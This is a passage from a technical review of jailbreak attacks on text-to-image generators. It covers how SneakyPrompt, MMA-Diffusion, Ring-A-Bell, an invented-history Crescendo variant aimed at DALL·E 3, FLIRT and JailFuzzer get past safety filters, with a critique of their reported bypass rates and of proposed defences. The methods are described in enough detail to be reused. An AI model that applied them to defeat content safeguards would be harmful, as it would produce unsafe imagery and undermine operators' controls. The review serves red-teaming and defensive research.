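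These are presented as attack success rates, and they are much higher than expected from the retests of Divide-and-Conquer and Perception-Guided Jailbreak. Differences in judging may explain part of the gap. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection", and pictures in the style of classical art are often borderline. Kharlapenko and colleagues labeled borderline pictures separately and did not count them as successes.

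The paper's figures also have some problems. Its headline rate of "up to 74.47%" comes from an old version of Stable Diffusion, with four pictures per prompt and the most favourable of three safety checkers. The paper calls that version 1.4 in the text but 1.5 in the results, and the text's list of tested systems omits Grok, which appears in the results. Some of the averages are wrong. One type has rates of 57.6%, 43.4% and 35.6% under the three checkers, which average 45.5%, but the paper gives 35.5%. The study is reasonable evidence that simple rewordings sometimes work on current services, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

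Hand-written prompts are also hard to classify as attacks with or without feedback. A person who sees one wording fail will probably write the next one differently, which is a form of attacker-side memory even if no program stores it. Mustafa and colleagues do not say how many drafts came before the prompts they counted, or whether the writers learned from earlier refusals.

### Why padding costs more when the target draws

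Padding does little to hinder an attack on a chat model, which can ignore it, but it can make a prompt too long for an image generator. Huang and colleagues found that Divide-and-Conquer prompts sometimes ran to more than 1,000 tokens. DALL·E 2 accepted at most 1,000 tokens and Hunyuan, a Chinese image generator, at most 256, so only 30% of the attack's prompts got through on DALL·E 2 and 2% on Hunyuan. CLIP's text encoder has a limit of 77 tokens, so a model that relies on it alone would normally not receive most of such a prompt.

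Adding words that reach the model can weaken the effect of the others on the picture. *Mind the Gap* provides some direct evidence of this from a small pilot for its own attack, which also rewrites prompts without querying the target. When the researchers allowed prompts of up to 77 words, the added text diluted the original content, and the pictures matched the request less closely and were of lower quality. They set the limit at 40 words. When they required prompts to look safer to their stand-in filters, the search favoured prompts that passed but no longer produced the intended content.

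In the scarf example, the picture passes the output filter only if w, the scarf's share of the encoding, is at most 0.5. Suppose a judge fails to notice the scarf when w is below 0.2. The attacker then has to choose an amount of padding that lowers w to between 0.2 and 0.5 before seeing any result.

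## SneakyPrompt and the search for substitute tokens

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sends a prompt to an image generator, checks whether a picture comes back and how well it fits the goal, and uses the result to choose the next prompt. The paper appeared in May 2023, five months before PAIR, so this way of attacking a stateless image generator did not come from the chat attacks.

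### How the search works

The attack starts with a prompt that the filter blocks. The program finds the words most likely to have caused the block and replaces only those, each with a few tokens from CLIP's vocabulary. The replacements must pass the filter and affect the image model much as the original word would, but they can be meaningless to a reader. With three tokens per word and 29,127 candidates for each token, a single word has about 25 trillion possible replacements, so the program can't try them all.

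Let g be the original request, x a candidate prompt and y the picture it produces. F(x) is 1 if the target blocks x and 0 if it returns a picture. The attacker wants an x for which

cos(I(y), T(g)) ≥ δ, subject to F(x) = 0

Here I and T are CLIP's image and text encoders, which the attacker runs locally, and δ is the lowest acceptable similarity. Yang, Hui and colleagues set δ at 0.26 and the query budget, Q, at 60. The program compares the picture with the text of the request because the filter blocked the picture of the request itself.

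The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A small neural network, the policy, proposes the replacement tokens. After query number q, the reward is

r(q) = cos(I(y), T(g)) if F(x) = 0

r(q) = −q / (10Q) if F(x) = 1

The reward is −0.01 for a block on the sixth query, −0.1 for a block on the sixtieth, and 0.26 for a picture that just reaches the threshold. The program then adjusts the network to reduce −r(q) ln P(C), where r(q) is the reward and P(C) is the probability that the network gave to the tokens it chose. Those tokens become more likely next time if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

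Only the attacker's program keeps any memory. The record a(t) consists mainly of the network's weights, along with the best prompt so far, and the program starts each goal with a new random network. A bare error message from the target is enough feedback, because SneakyPrompt turns a refusal into one negative number.

### Bypass rates, and what happened with a new seed

Yang, Hui and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, protected by six different filters, one at a time, and DALL·E 2, protected by OpenAI's own filtering. They used 200 unsafe prompts written by GPT-3.5. For one filter, which blocked cats and dogs, they used 100 harmless prompts about those animals so that they could print examples.

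| Filter | Bypass rate | Average queries | Bypass rate on re-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | 100% | 9.5 | 69% |
| Keyword list | 100% | 2.3 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 79% | 19.7 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 17.2 | 72% |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 22.3 | 70% |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 99% | 17.3 | 59% |
| DALL·E 2's own | 57% | 24.5 | 100% |

The last column covers only prompts that had passed once, which the researchers sent again with new seeds. A text filter acts before the seed has any effect, so a prompt that passes once will keep passing until the operator changes the filter. Image filters blocked about 30–40% of the re-used prompts. The search can stop as soon as one image is good enough, so some of its successes come from a lucky seed.

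DALL·E 2 accepted every re-used prompt, which fits the later inference by Villa and colleagues that it mostly checked text, but the new pictures resembled explicit images less. The researchers compared sets of pictures using FID, a distance measure on which a lower score means a closer resemblance. Against a collection of real explicit images, Stable Diffusion's unfiltered pictures scored 113 and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. The DALL·E 2 pictures scored 187 when the search first found the prompts and 243 on re-use, which is closer to the score for cats and dogs. FID tends to run high for small sets, and DALL·E 2 has its own visual style, so the absolute numbers are rough, but these factors less easily explain the higher score on re-use.

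All the rates in the table are bypass rates. An earlier version of the paper counted a bypass only if the picture kept the unsafe content. The final version counts any adversarial prompt that passes the filter, yet its main figures are the same. It also has no judge checking individual pictures, so it doesn't give an attack success rate.

Even so, the DALL·E 2 result was new. The researchers tried six earlier methods on DALL·E 2, including the prompt dilution of Rando and colleagues. Five never succeeded, and the other succeeded 1% of the time.

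### How much the feedback helped

Brute force, which picks tokens at random and learns nothing, most closely resembles SneakyPrompt without a memory. Both methods reached a 100% bypass rate against Stable Diffusion's own filter, but brute force took 1,094 queries on average, while SneakyPrompt took 9.5. Two other searches, which used a local text encoder to help choose tokens, took 189 and 405 queries and succeeded less often.

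The difference can't all be credited to memory. Brute force was allowed 5,000 queries, while SneakyPrompt was limited to 60 and had extra rules for stopping early. Yang, Hui and colleagues credit these rules as well as the learning. A network that starts at random and gets about nine updates can't learn much about 29,127 tokens. A fairer comparison would give both searches the same stopping rules and a limit of 60 queries.

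Another variant ignores the returned pictures and uses only whether the prompt passed the filter. It compares the candidate prompt with the original request as text, on the attacker's own computer, and queries the target only when the two are close enough. This version needed only 2.2 queries and had a bypass rate of 96%, but its pictures were less like the intended ones, with an FID of 149 instead of 108. Using the returned pictures therefore mostly helped the attack keep its intended content and did little to get prompts past the filter.

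### Searching on a stand-in and transferring the result

The text-only variant still queries the target to check whether each prompt passes. Two other attacks do their entire search offline, so their record a(t) contains results from a stand-in, and the target receives only the finished prompts.

A different group, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MMA-Diffusion*, search on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their program starts with random tokens and looks for a prompt x that maximises

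cos(T(g), T(x))

without using any word on a list of sensitive terms. At each step, it uses the encoder's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the similarity, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. Gradients show how the output would change with small changes to the input, and computing them requires the encoder's weights. Stable Diffusion's are public.

On 1,000 sexual captions, an average of 68% of the prompts produced explicit content with one picture, and 83% did so at least once in four pictures, according to three automatic detectors. When the researchers sent the same prompts to SDXL, a newer model with a different arrangement of text encoders, without searching again, these attack success rates fell to 45% and 74%. On the commercial services Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, they report attack success rates of 83% and 90% with ten queries, as judged by people.

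MMA-Diffusion has a second method, for image editing, which makes small changes to an uploaded picture so that the edited result passes the output filter. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this method assumes internal information about the safety checker, so it needs more access than the text search.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) introduced Ring-A-Bell in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* The attack requires only a general text encoder, which need not belong to the target model. They designed it mainly for cases where developers have tried to remove a concept from the model itself. Such a model may never refuse a prompt, so a search that depends on refusals would get little information from it.

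The attack first works out how the encoder represents the concept. Suppose a developer has removed scarves. The attacker writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the scarf, such as "an otter in a scarf" and "an otter", and averages the differences between their encodings:

c = (1/N) Σ [T(with scarf) − T(without scarf)]

It then adds a multiple of c to the encoding of an ordinary prompt and searches for a string of tokens whose encoding is as close as possible to the sum. The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates, so it uses only the encoder's outputs, not its gradients. Hsu and colleagues report that the resulting prompts raised the rate of inappropriate images by more than 30% for most concept-removal methods. They also tried some of the prompts on four online services, including Midjourney and DALL·E 2.

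Yang, Gao and colleagues criticise Ring-A-Bell for giving little control over the details of the picture. It has this limitation because it adds a general concept to a prompt, whereas MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt each aim at one particular request. Of the three, only SneakyPrompt checks the target's pictures during the search. This takes dozens of queries per goal, which cost money and may attract the operator's attention.

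### Two ways to fail

Suppose d measures how far a prompt's meaning has moved from the original request, where 0 is the request itself and 1 is something unrelated. Suppose also that the filter blocks everything below 0.4, and the image model stops producing the intended content above 0.7.

- At d = 0.2, the prompt is still recognisable and the filter blocks it.
- At d = 0.55, the prompt passes and the picture shows the goal.
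- At d = 0.9, the prompt passes but the picture shows something else.

SneakyPrompt adjusts a prompt's position as results come in. After the filter blocks five attempts in a row, it replaces another word, which moves the prompt to the right. It stops once it would have to replace 30% of the tokens, because by then the prompt has probably lost its original goal. An offline search has to choose a position without knowing either limit. If the operator tightens the filter until it blocks everything below 0.75, the two limits cross and neither kind of search can succeed.

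Measurements by Yang, Hui and colleagues on Stable Diffusion show that there can be little room between a prompt that the filter blocks and one that no longer produces the intended picture. They rescaled each filter's score so that anything above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Against the keyword list, the average score fell from 1 to 0, and the pictures' similarity to the goal was 0.291, almost the same as the 0.298 for the original requests without a filter. Against the text classifier, the average score fell from 0.976 to 0.482, just inside the limit, and similarity fell to 0.267, barely above the 0.26 that the attack required. The text classifier also had the lowest bypass rate of the Stable Diffusion filters.

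*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a later search that uses the two limits to choose between candidates. It keeps the candidate that passes the text filter or, if they tie, the one whose image is closer to the goal.

These attacks work because the filter and the image model interpret the same tokens differently, which the single line leaves out. A nonsense string might be at 0.8 for the filter and 0.1 for the model. The more closely the two interpretations match, the fewer substitutes will work.

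### Filters that read for meaning

Substitute tokens also make a prompt look strange. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) argues that this makes token-level attacks easier to detect, and *Mirage* notes that MMA-Diffusion's prompts have high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns them very low probability. Rejecting words that aren't in a dictionary does not stop the attack. When Yang, Hui and colleagues added such a check, they got around it by limiting the search to 10,000 common English words, which took only about three more queries on average.

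A language model filter is harder to evade because it can infer the subject from the words the attacker left unchanged. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, argue that this makes token-level changes unreliable. They reran several older attacks on SneakyPrompt's 200 prompts, targeting the open image model FLUX.1-schnell. The last three filters in the table are language models, including ShieldLM, which was trained specifically to detect unsafe text. The Perception-Guided Jailbreak attack replaces a word with a readable description of something that looks similar.

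| Text filter | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Perception-Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 97.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Small text classifier | 14.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| ShieldLM | 8.9% | 26.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.5% | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.5% | 54.5% | 62.5% |

Each attack did worse against all three language models than against the keyword list. Readable swaps passed more often than SneakyPrompt's, so SneakyPrompt's odd wording probably explains some of its difficulty. It can't explain all of it, because even the readable swaps mostly failed against ShieldLM. MMA-Diffusion's pictures also matched the goal less closely, with an average similarity of about 0.23, compared with 0.288 for the unmodified prompts. FLUX.1 uses the T5 text encoder, and a search on CLIP's encoder may not transfer well to it.

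The exact rates are less convincing, because Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, OptJail, and ran the older ones themselves. The small text classifier isn't a language model of the new kind, yet it blocked SneakyPrompt almost as well as ShieldLM did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its strictness, since it rejected 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions. But it appears to be the same classifier that SneakyPrompt passed 79% of the time in its own paper, on the same 200 prompts. Changing the image model shouldn't make that much difference to a filter that reads only the text. SneakyPrompt may have performed badly in the rerun, in which case its 8.9% against ShieldLM is too low as well.

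## Crescendo compressed into one prompt: the DALL·E 3 experiment

Crescendo escalates over a conversation, so it should lose its advantage against a target that doesn't remember earlier turns. One way around this is to write a made-up conversation into the prompt. The Single-Turn Crescendo Attack (STCA) sends one message that recounts a series of earlier requests and responses, each a little closer to the goal, and ends with a new request.

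STCA works on a stateless target because the invented history is part of the request x. The attacker writes the whole prompt before sending anything, so there is no record a(t) and no update rule U. STCA therefore uses Crescendo's escalation without its feedback, which makes it more like the Divide-and-Conquer rewriting attack than like PAIR.

### The text version

Aqrawi and Abbasi (2024), in *Well, that escalated quickly*, introduced STCA as an attack on chat models. They tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude and several Llama models in two scenarios, one meant to produce swearing and the other a false rumour that a famous singer was related to Hitler. Each prompt described three turns, and most of the models complied in both scenarios. The paper gives colour-coded outcomes instead of success rates, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. It also lists Llama 3 models both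 among those that spread the rumour and as the only ones that refused outright.

Aqrawi and Abbasi assumed that the attack would work better if the invented history borrowed from a real conversation, because the model would recognise its own words. The model's replies may matter less than they assumed. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined the user's turns from human-written jailbreak conversations into one prompt, leaving out the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 70.6% to 95.9% across several chat models, and were up to 17.5 percentage points higher than for the original conversations. The comparison may overstate the advantage of single prompts, since one of the paper's measures uses the best of three versions.

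A chat model can answer all those turns one by one in a single reply, but an image generator has to fit everything into one picture. Success on chat models is therefore weak evidence that the attack will work on image generators.

### The image version

Kwartler, Bagan and colleagues, including Aqrawi and Abbasi, tested this on DALL·E 3 in *An indicator for effectiveness of text-to-image guardrails* (2024). In the image version, the invented history describes pictures that the system has supposedly already made, adding something to the scene in each of three steps. The closing request is for a harmless finishing touch, so all the forbidden content is in the history.

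The researchers used 101 scenarios involving violence, public figures, drugs and medical advice, racism and stereotypes, or personal information. A language model without the usual safety restrictions wrote the scenarios and expanded each into an STCA prompt. The researchers sent the short and expanded versions to DALL·E 3 through its API and, as a control, to FLUX.1 schnell, an open image model. FLUX didn't refuse any prompts, so the researchers treated it as uncensored.

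GPT-4o labelled each picture safe or unsafe, and people then reviewed the ones it had labelled unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe pictures, short prompts | Unsafe pictures, STCA prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 1.3% | 18.5% | 14.2 times |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 18.1% | 42.7% | 2.4 times |

DALL·E 3 still refused 58.4% of the STCA prompts, a bypass rate of 41.6%, and more than half of the pictures it returned were safe. The 18.5% figure is close to an attack success rate, but GPT-4o checked for unsafe elements, such as weapons, blood or a public figure, and the paper doesn't describe a check that the picture matched the scenario.

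### Did DALL·E 3 act like an uncensored model?

Kwartler and colleagues conclude that STCA pushes a guarded model to act like an uncensored one. They compare DALL·E 3's 18.5% rate of unsafe pictures on STCA prompts with Flux's 18.1% on short prompts. On the same STCA prompts, Flux produced unsafe pictures more than twice as often as DALL·E 3. Kwartler and colleagues also note that DALL·E 3 returned a picture for 41.6% of STCA prompts, close to Flux's 42.7%, but this match means very little because the DALL·E 3 figure counts all pictures and the Flux figure counts only unsafe ones.

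A better comparison counts only the pictures that DALL·E 3 returned for STCA prompts. About 44% of these were unsafe (18.5 / 41.6), almost the same as for Flux. This suggests that refusals provided most of the protection, and that DALL·E 3 did little to make the remaining pictures safer. The comparison can't confirm this, because the prompts that got through were probably milder than the ones DALL·E 3 refused.

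The increase on Flux is more of a problem for the paper's conclusion. Flux had no refusals to overcome, so the attack must have raised the rate in some other way. Kwartler and colleagues acknowledge that STCA prompts seem to put more violating content into the picture. If that effect multiplied DALL·E 3's rate by the same factor of 2.4, its unsafe output would have risen from 1.3% to about 3.1%. The remaining sixfold increase, to 18.5%, would then be due to weaker guardrails.

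That estimate assumes that the effect multiplies the rate. If the effect instead added the same number of percentage points on both models, it would more than account for DALL·E 3's increase, because the rate rose by 24.6 points on Flux and 17.2 on DALL·E 3. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, since DALL·E 3 also refused far fewer of the STCA prompts than of the short ones.

Flux also differs from DALL·E 3 in more than its safeguards. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), the schnell version learns to mimic the output of another Flux model in fewer steps, sometimes only one. How often an unguarded model produces unsafe pictures depends partly on how well it understands and draws what the prompt describes.

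In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They tested seven open models with all external safeguards disabled. On the same set of long, detailed unsafe prompts, the average share of unsafe pictures ranged from 20% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to 61.3% for Janus Pro, a model that combines language understanding with image generation. In a separate test with 50 unsafe prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80% of the time. Across the models, the safety classifier labelled 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe.

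This weakens Kwartler and colleagues' proposal to measure a model's guardrails against an uncensored control. Compared with a control at 20%, DALL·E 3's 18.5% would suggest that its guardrails failed almost completely, but compared with a control at 61.3%, it would suggest that they still stopped most unsafe pictures. The best control would be the same image model without its safeguards, which usually only the operator can test.

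### The control that was missing

The STCA prompts included an invented history that the short prompts lacked, but they were also longer, described the scene in stages and repeated its main elements. Sometimes they also changed the content. In one published example, the short prompt describes a named public figure burning a book, while the STCA version describes a man who resembles him and adds a building on fire.

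Any of these changes could affect the result. A lookalike might get past a filter that blocks the name, and an extra fire gives the judge something else to flag. Repetition may matter too, since much of the added text in an STCA prompt describes the forbidden scene again, unlike the padding in prompt dilution. That could explain why such long prompts made Flux's pictures less safe instead of causing semantic drift.

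To isolate the invented history, the experiment needed a third version of each prompt, with the same details in the same order but presented as an ordinary description. If u is the share of prompts that produce an unsafe picture, the full increase divides into two parts:

u(STCA) − u(short) = [u(STCA) − u(detailed)] + [u(detailed) − u(short)]

The first bracket is the effect of the invented history, and the second is the effect of the added detail. For DALL·E 3, the paper reports only their sum, 17.2 percentage points. The history would have added 3.5 points if the detailed version had produced unsafe pictures 15% of the time, but 15.5 points if it had produced them 3% of the time.

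Some evidence suggests that detail alone could explain much of the attack's success. Deng and Chen's Divide-and-Conquer prompts have no invented history, yet they passed DALL·E 3's filters more often than the STCA prompts did. The two studies used different goals and ran at different times, so this doesn't show that the history was useless, only that an attack can reach such a bypass rate without one.

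Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) ran a similar control on chat models in *Automating Deception*. They sent the last request of 1,500 five-turn attacks to seven models, once with the real conversation and once alone. GPT-4o Mini complied with 33.5% of requests about illegal activities when it had the conversation and 0.7% when it didn't. But GPT-4o complied with offensive requests less often with the conversation (66.0%) than without it (73.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never complied either way. So a history doesn't always help the attacker, even when the history is real.

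Deleting the history wouldn't work as a control for the image attack. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, the last request still named the harmful subject, but in the image version of STCA only the harmless finishing touch would remain, so a safe picture wouldn't show whether the claimed history mattered. The control has to keep the scene and remove only the claim that the system has drawn it before.

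Comparing the STCA prompts with DALL·E 3's revised versions, as Villa and colleagues did with other prompts, could have shown whether the language model turned the invented pictures into a new description of the forbidden scene. It could also have shown whether this happened less often when the same details came without a history.

### What the percentages rest on

It isn't clear how many pictures each percentage is based on. None of the four rates in the table corresponds to a whole number of pictures out of 101. For example, 18 pictures would be 17.8% and 19 would be 18.8%, but the paper gives 18.5%. The researchers may have counted variations of the scenarios separately, made several pictures per prompt or left out some failed requests, but the paper doesn't explain.

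If the sample was about 100, the rise on DALL·E 3 is still much too large to be chance. The 14-fold figure is far less certain, because 1.3% would be only one or two pictures, and 19 unsafe pictures would be a 19-fold increase over one but a 9.5-fold increase over two. Some prompts were also variations on the same idea, such as a shark attack with different victims, so the 101 prompts provide less evidence than 101 unrelated ones would.

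The human reviewers checked only the pictures that GPT-4o had called unsafe. They could remove those wrongly labelled unsafe but could not find unsafe pictures that GPT-4o had missed, so the true rates may be higher. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how often a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed violations in DALL·E 3 pictures of hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence. Gemini detected 69% of the explicit violations that people had identified, ranging from 37% for suicide to 84% for graphic violence and hate.

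If GPT-4o also detected 69% of the unsafe pictures, the true rate for STCA on DALL·E 3 would be about 27% instead of 18.5%. The other three rates would rise in the same proportion, so the 14-fold increase wouldn't change unless GPT-4o missed a larger share of unsafe pictures from one type of prompt than from the other. That could happen if STCA worked better in some categories than in others. A human check of a random sample of the pictures labeled "safe" would have shown whether it did.

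Kwartler and colleagues' review of "unsafe" pictures was worthwhile. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' test, people judged only about half of the pictures Gemini flagged to be explicit violations. But those people also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a different group of reviewers might have given Kwartler and colleagues a noticeably different result.

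No published replication appears to exist, and an exact one is no longer possible because OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3. Anyone can still repeat the Flux half of the experiment, since Flux's weights are public. Testing the detailed prompts without the history would show how much of the increase from 18.1% to 42.7% came from detail alone.

### Checking whether the conversation took place

Kwartler and colleagues suggest that a system could detect STCA by checking whether the conversation described in the prompt really happened. A stateless image API has no earlier conversation, so any claim about a previous picture must be false or refer to something outside the request. But honest users might make such claims too. A developer whose app keeps its own chat history could paste a summary of it into each prompt, and someone might describe a picture they made yesterday and ask for another like it.

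On a service that does keep conversations, the check would have to find claims about the past within ordinary text and compare them with the record. Existing proposals protect the message history instead. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, showed that when a chat service accepts whatever history the user's software sends, adding an invented model reply to that history could jailbreak nearly all the chat models they tested. They recommend storing the history on the operator's servers, which can be expensive, or adding a cryptographic signature so that the service can detect changes. Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, describe a similar attack on a Gemini image model but give no success rate. A signature would expose a forged message in the history, but STCA puts its invented history in the user's own message, which needs no signature.

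Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called pretext stripping, in which the safety system evaluates the final request without the conversation before it. This could backfire against the image version of STCA. If the image model still received the narrated conversation but the filter did not, the filter would evaluate only the harmless final request.

Even if the system could check the history perfectly, an attacker could easily describe the same scene without claiming that it has appeared before. How much protection the check adds therefore depends on the first bracket in the equation above, which nobody has measured. A true history doesn't guarantee safety either, since the original Crescendo uses real conversations. A filter that checks the whole scene described in the prompt, or the finished picture, doesn't need to verify that the conversation took place.

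## Attacker models that learn from the returned image

PAIR and TAP send every prompt as a new request, so their method should also work on a stateless image generator. SneakyPrompt already works this way, using a small neural network to search for tokens. The attacks below use language models, so they write readable prompts and can store past attempts in a list.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose an operator has banned scarves and the attacker wants a picture of an otter wearing one. Each round has five steps:

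1. **Propose.** The attacker model writes one or more prompts, using the goal and its record.
2. **Query.** The program sends a prompt to the generator as a new request.
3. **Read.** If a picture comes back, a classifier or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) examines it.
4. **Score.** A judge rates how close the result is to an otter in a scarf.
5. **Revise.** The program adds the result to the record, and the attacker model tries again.

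The update rule is the same as for the chat attacks, a(t) = U(a(t−1), x(t), y(t)), except that y(t) is a picture or a refusal. The table compares PAIR and TAP with JailFuzzer, the image attack that most resembles TAP.

| Step | PAIR | TAP | JailFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | One prompt | Several versions per branch | Five versions |
| Select before querying | No | Drops off-topic versions | Sends only the most promising version |
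| Read | Text reply | Text reply | Picture or block |
| Score | Judge model | Evaluator model, out of 10 | Similarity between picture and goal |
| Revise from | Up to two earlier failures | The branch's own history | Prompts that worked, including for other goals |

TAP does much of its selection after the target has replied, while JailFuzzer does it beforehand, which saves queries.

In 2024 promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, published a simplified version of TAP for DALL·E 3 but reported no success rate. Chen and colleagues describe their attack, OptJail, as a version of the iterative approach used by PAIR and similar chat attacks. FLIRT had used this kind of approach on image generators two months before PAIR appeared.

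### FLIRT and ART: a short memory and almost none

In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave a small language model an instruction and four example prompts and asked it to write another prompt. Two image classifiers then checked the picture generated from the new prompt. If either classified the picture as unsafe, the program could add the prompt to the examples. The attacker model never received the picture, and its only memory was the list of examples.

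The researchers tried several ways of updating the list. The "scoring" strategy keeps the prompts whose pictures the classifiers rate as most unsafe. If the four examples score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, a new prompt that scores 0.65 replaces the one that scored 0.4. In 1,000 rounds against Stable Diffusion 1.4, 85.2% of the prompts written under this strategy produced unsafe pictures. A baseline that never updated its examples reached 33.6%.

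That comparison overstates FLIRT's success, because the attacker model tended to repeat prompts that worked, and only 57.1% of its prompts were unique. A strategy that replaced only the newest example, and usually only with a better one, reached a 69.7% success rate with 97.3% of its prompts unique. This is still about twice the baseline's rate, so the feedback clearly helped. These rates count prompts rather than goals, since FLIRT has no fixed goal and accepts any unsafe picture.

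An input filter could also easily have caught many of FLIRT's prompts. In a test with one set of starting examples, a text classifier rated 82.7% of the prompts for Stable Diffusion as toxic. Adding a penalty for toxic wording reduced this to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of prompts that produced unsafe pictures from 93.2% to 53.6%. On one version of Stable Diffusion with added safety measures, however, that share rose from 84.7% to 98.2% with the penalty.

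Mehrabi and colleagues also tested whether errors by the image classifiers would mislead the attack. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the scoring strategy still reached 77.6%. But real classifiers also make consistent errors, which random flips don't simulate. If a classifier always mistakes red scarves for blood, an attacker model that learns from it will keep writing prompts for red scarves.

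*ART* (2024) describes an attack with almost no memory. The attack looks for harmless-sounding prompts that produce unsafe pictures, since ordinary users might enter them by accident. A vision-language model examines the latest prompt and picture and suggests a change, and a second language model makes it. Neither model receives the earlier rounds. The judges score the prompts and pictures only after the last round, so ART can't detect success during a run.

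For each of seven categories of harm, the researchers ran ART five times, with 51 prompts per run. They then generated five pictures with different seeds for each prompt that passed their text checks. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.25% of all prompts produced at least one picture that a detector flagged. Ordinary photo captions did so 6.27% of the time, which the researchers attribute mainly to oversensitive detectors. The generators had no external filters, so these results measure how often harmless wording led to a flagged picture, not how well ART gets past safeguards. The paper covers DALL·E 3 and Midjourney only as case studies.

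### JailFuzzer: remembering what worked for other goals

JailFuzzer, named Atlas in an earlier version of the paper, has a much larger memory. It is named after fuzz testing, which finds software faults by feeding a program many altered inputs. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* describes its two agents, which are language models with access to tools and a memory.

The "mutation agent" is a vision-language model. It checks whether the target returned a real picture or a block, such as a plain black image. If there is a picture, CLIP measures its similarity to the original request, and a score of at least 0.26 ends the search. Otherwise the agent writes five new versions of the prompt, trying to make it more acceptable to the filter if the last attempt was blocked, or to restore the meaning if the picture was too far from the goal.

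The "oracle agent" then chooses between the five versions without querying the target. If the previous prompt was blocked, the agent imitates the filter, using up to ten similar prompts that passed and up to ten that failed. If the previous image was a poor match, it rates how closely each version keeps the meaning of the original request. The program sends only the highest-scoring version.

JailFuzzer works through a pool of goals and shares its memory between them. In the first pass, it allows up to four queries per goal. It then returns to the goals that failed for up to five more passes of ten queries each, for a maximum of 54 per goal. Each pass starts from the original request, but the memory now contains prompts that worked for other goals.

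The researchers used the same 200 unsafe prompts and 100 cat and dog prompts as SneakyPrompt, and a similar set of filters. In a harmless test with a filter that blocked pictures of dogs, one successful prompt described a police officer's loyal companion without using the word "dog". The table gives the results for one pair of agents on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E 3.

| Target and filter | Bypass rate | Average queries | Bypass rate on re-use |
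|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, own filter | 100% | 7.0 | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion, keyword list | 100% | 2.9 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion, text classifier | 88% | 15.5 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion, image classifier | 100% | 6.9 | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion, CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 8.4 | 51% |
| Stable Diffusion, cat and dog classifier | 97% | 10.1 | 51% |
| DALL·E 3, own safeguards | 82% | 15.3 | 68% |

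SneakyPrompt already passed most of these filters nearly every time, so JailFuzzer improved on it mainly by using fewer queries. Against the three image classifiers, JailFuzzer needed about 7 to 10 queries, compared with 17 to 22 in SneakyPrompt's own paper. JailFuzzer's prompts also read like normal sentences, so a filter that rejected improbable text did not lower its bypass rate.

The bypass rate here is stricter than usual because the picture also has to resemble the request, but it does not measure attack success because no judge checks whether the picture is unsafe. This matters most for DALL·E 3, whose pictures had an FID of 309 against real explicit images, no closer than pictures of cats and dogs, at 299. DALL·E 3's distinctive style, which the researchers point to, may explain part of the distance, but the score is not evidence that 82% of the goals produced explicit pictures.

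The DALL·E 3 sample was also small. The rate of 81.93% fits 68 successes out of 83 prompts, presumably because some of the 100 original prompts were excluded after DALL·E 3 accepted them. The average number of queries is uncertain too, since the text gives 13.38 but the table gives 15.26 and 14.49 for two versions of the attack.

### How much JailFuzzer's memory helped

JailFuzzer tested its attack with and without memory against Stable Diffusion's own filter. Memory raised the bypass rate from 81.65% to 100% and reduced the average number of queries from 12.1 to 7.0. The percentages fit a sample of 109 prompts, of which 89 succeeded without memory.

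The gain of about 18 percentage points is good evidence that keeping a record helps an attack even when the target has no memory. But it was measured on one fairly weak filter and mostly reflects experience from other goals. Even without the memory, the agent had the original request and the current version of it. The researchers acknowledge that JailFuzzer performs less well on a single goal with no stored experience.

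More memory sometimes made the attack less effective. When the researchers raised the number of past successes given to the mutation agent from 5 to 20, the bypass rate fell to about 50%. They attribute this to the long context, which exceeded the model's limit and distracted it from the task. The same setting appears to control how many new versions the agent writes, so memory may not be the only cause. PAIR also got stuck in long runs.

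The paper also tests a chat attack, LLM-Fuzzer, on an image generator. LLM-Fuzzer alters ready-made jailbreak templates, which wrap a harmful question in text designed to make a chat model answer it. It got past Stable Diffusion's two text filters 58% and 51% of the time, compared with 100% and 88% for JailFuzzer. On GPT-3.5, LLM-Fuzzer's success rate fell from 96% to 52% when the researchers removed its templates. These results support the prediction that the loop carries over to image generators better than the chat attacks' tactics do.

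### OptJail: learning from the reason for a refusal

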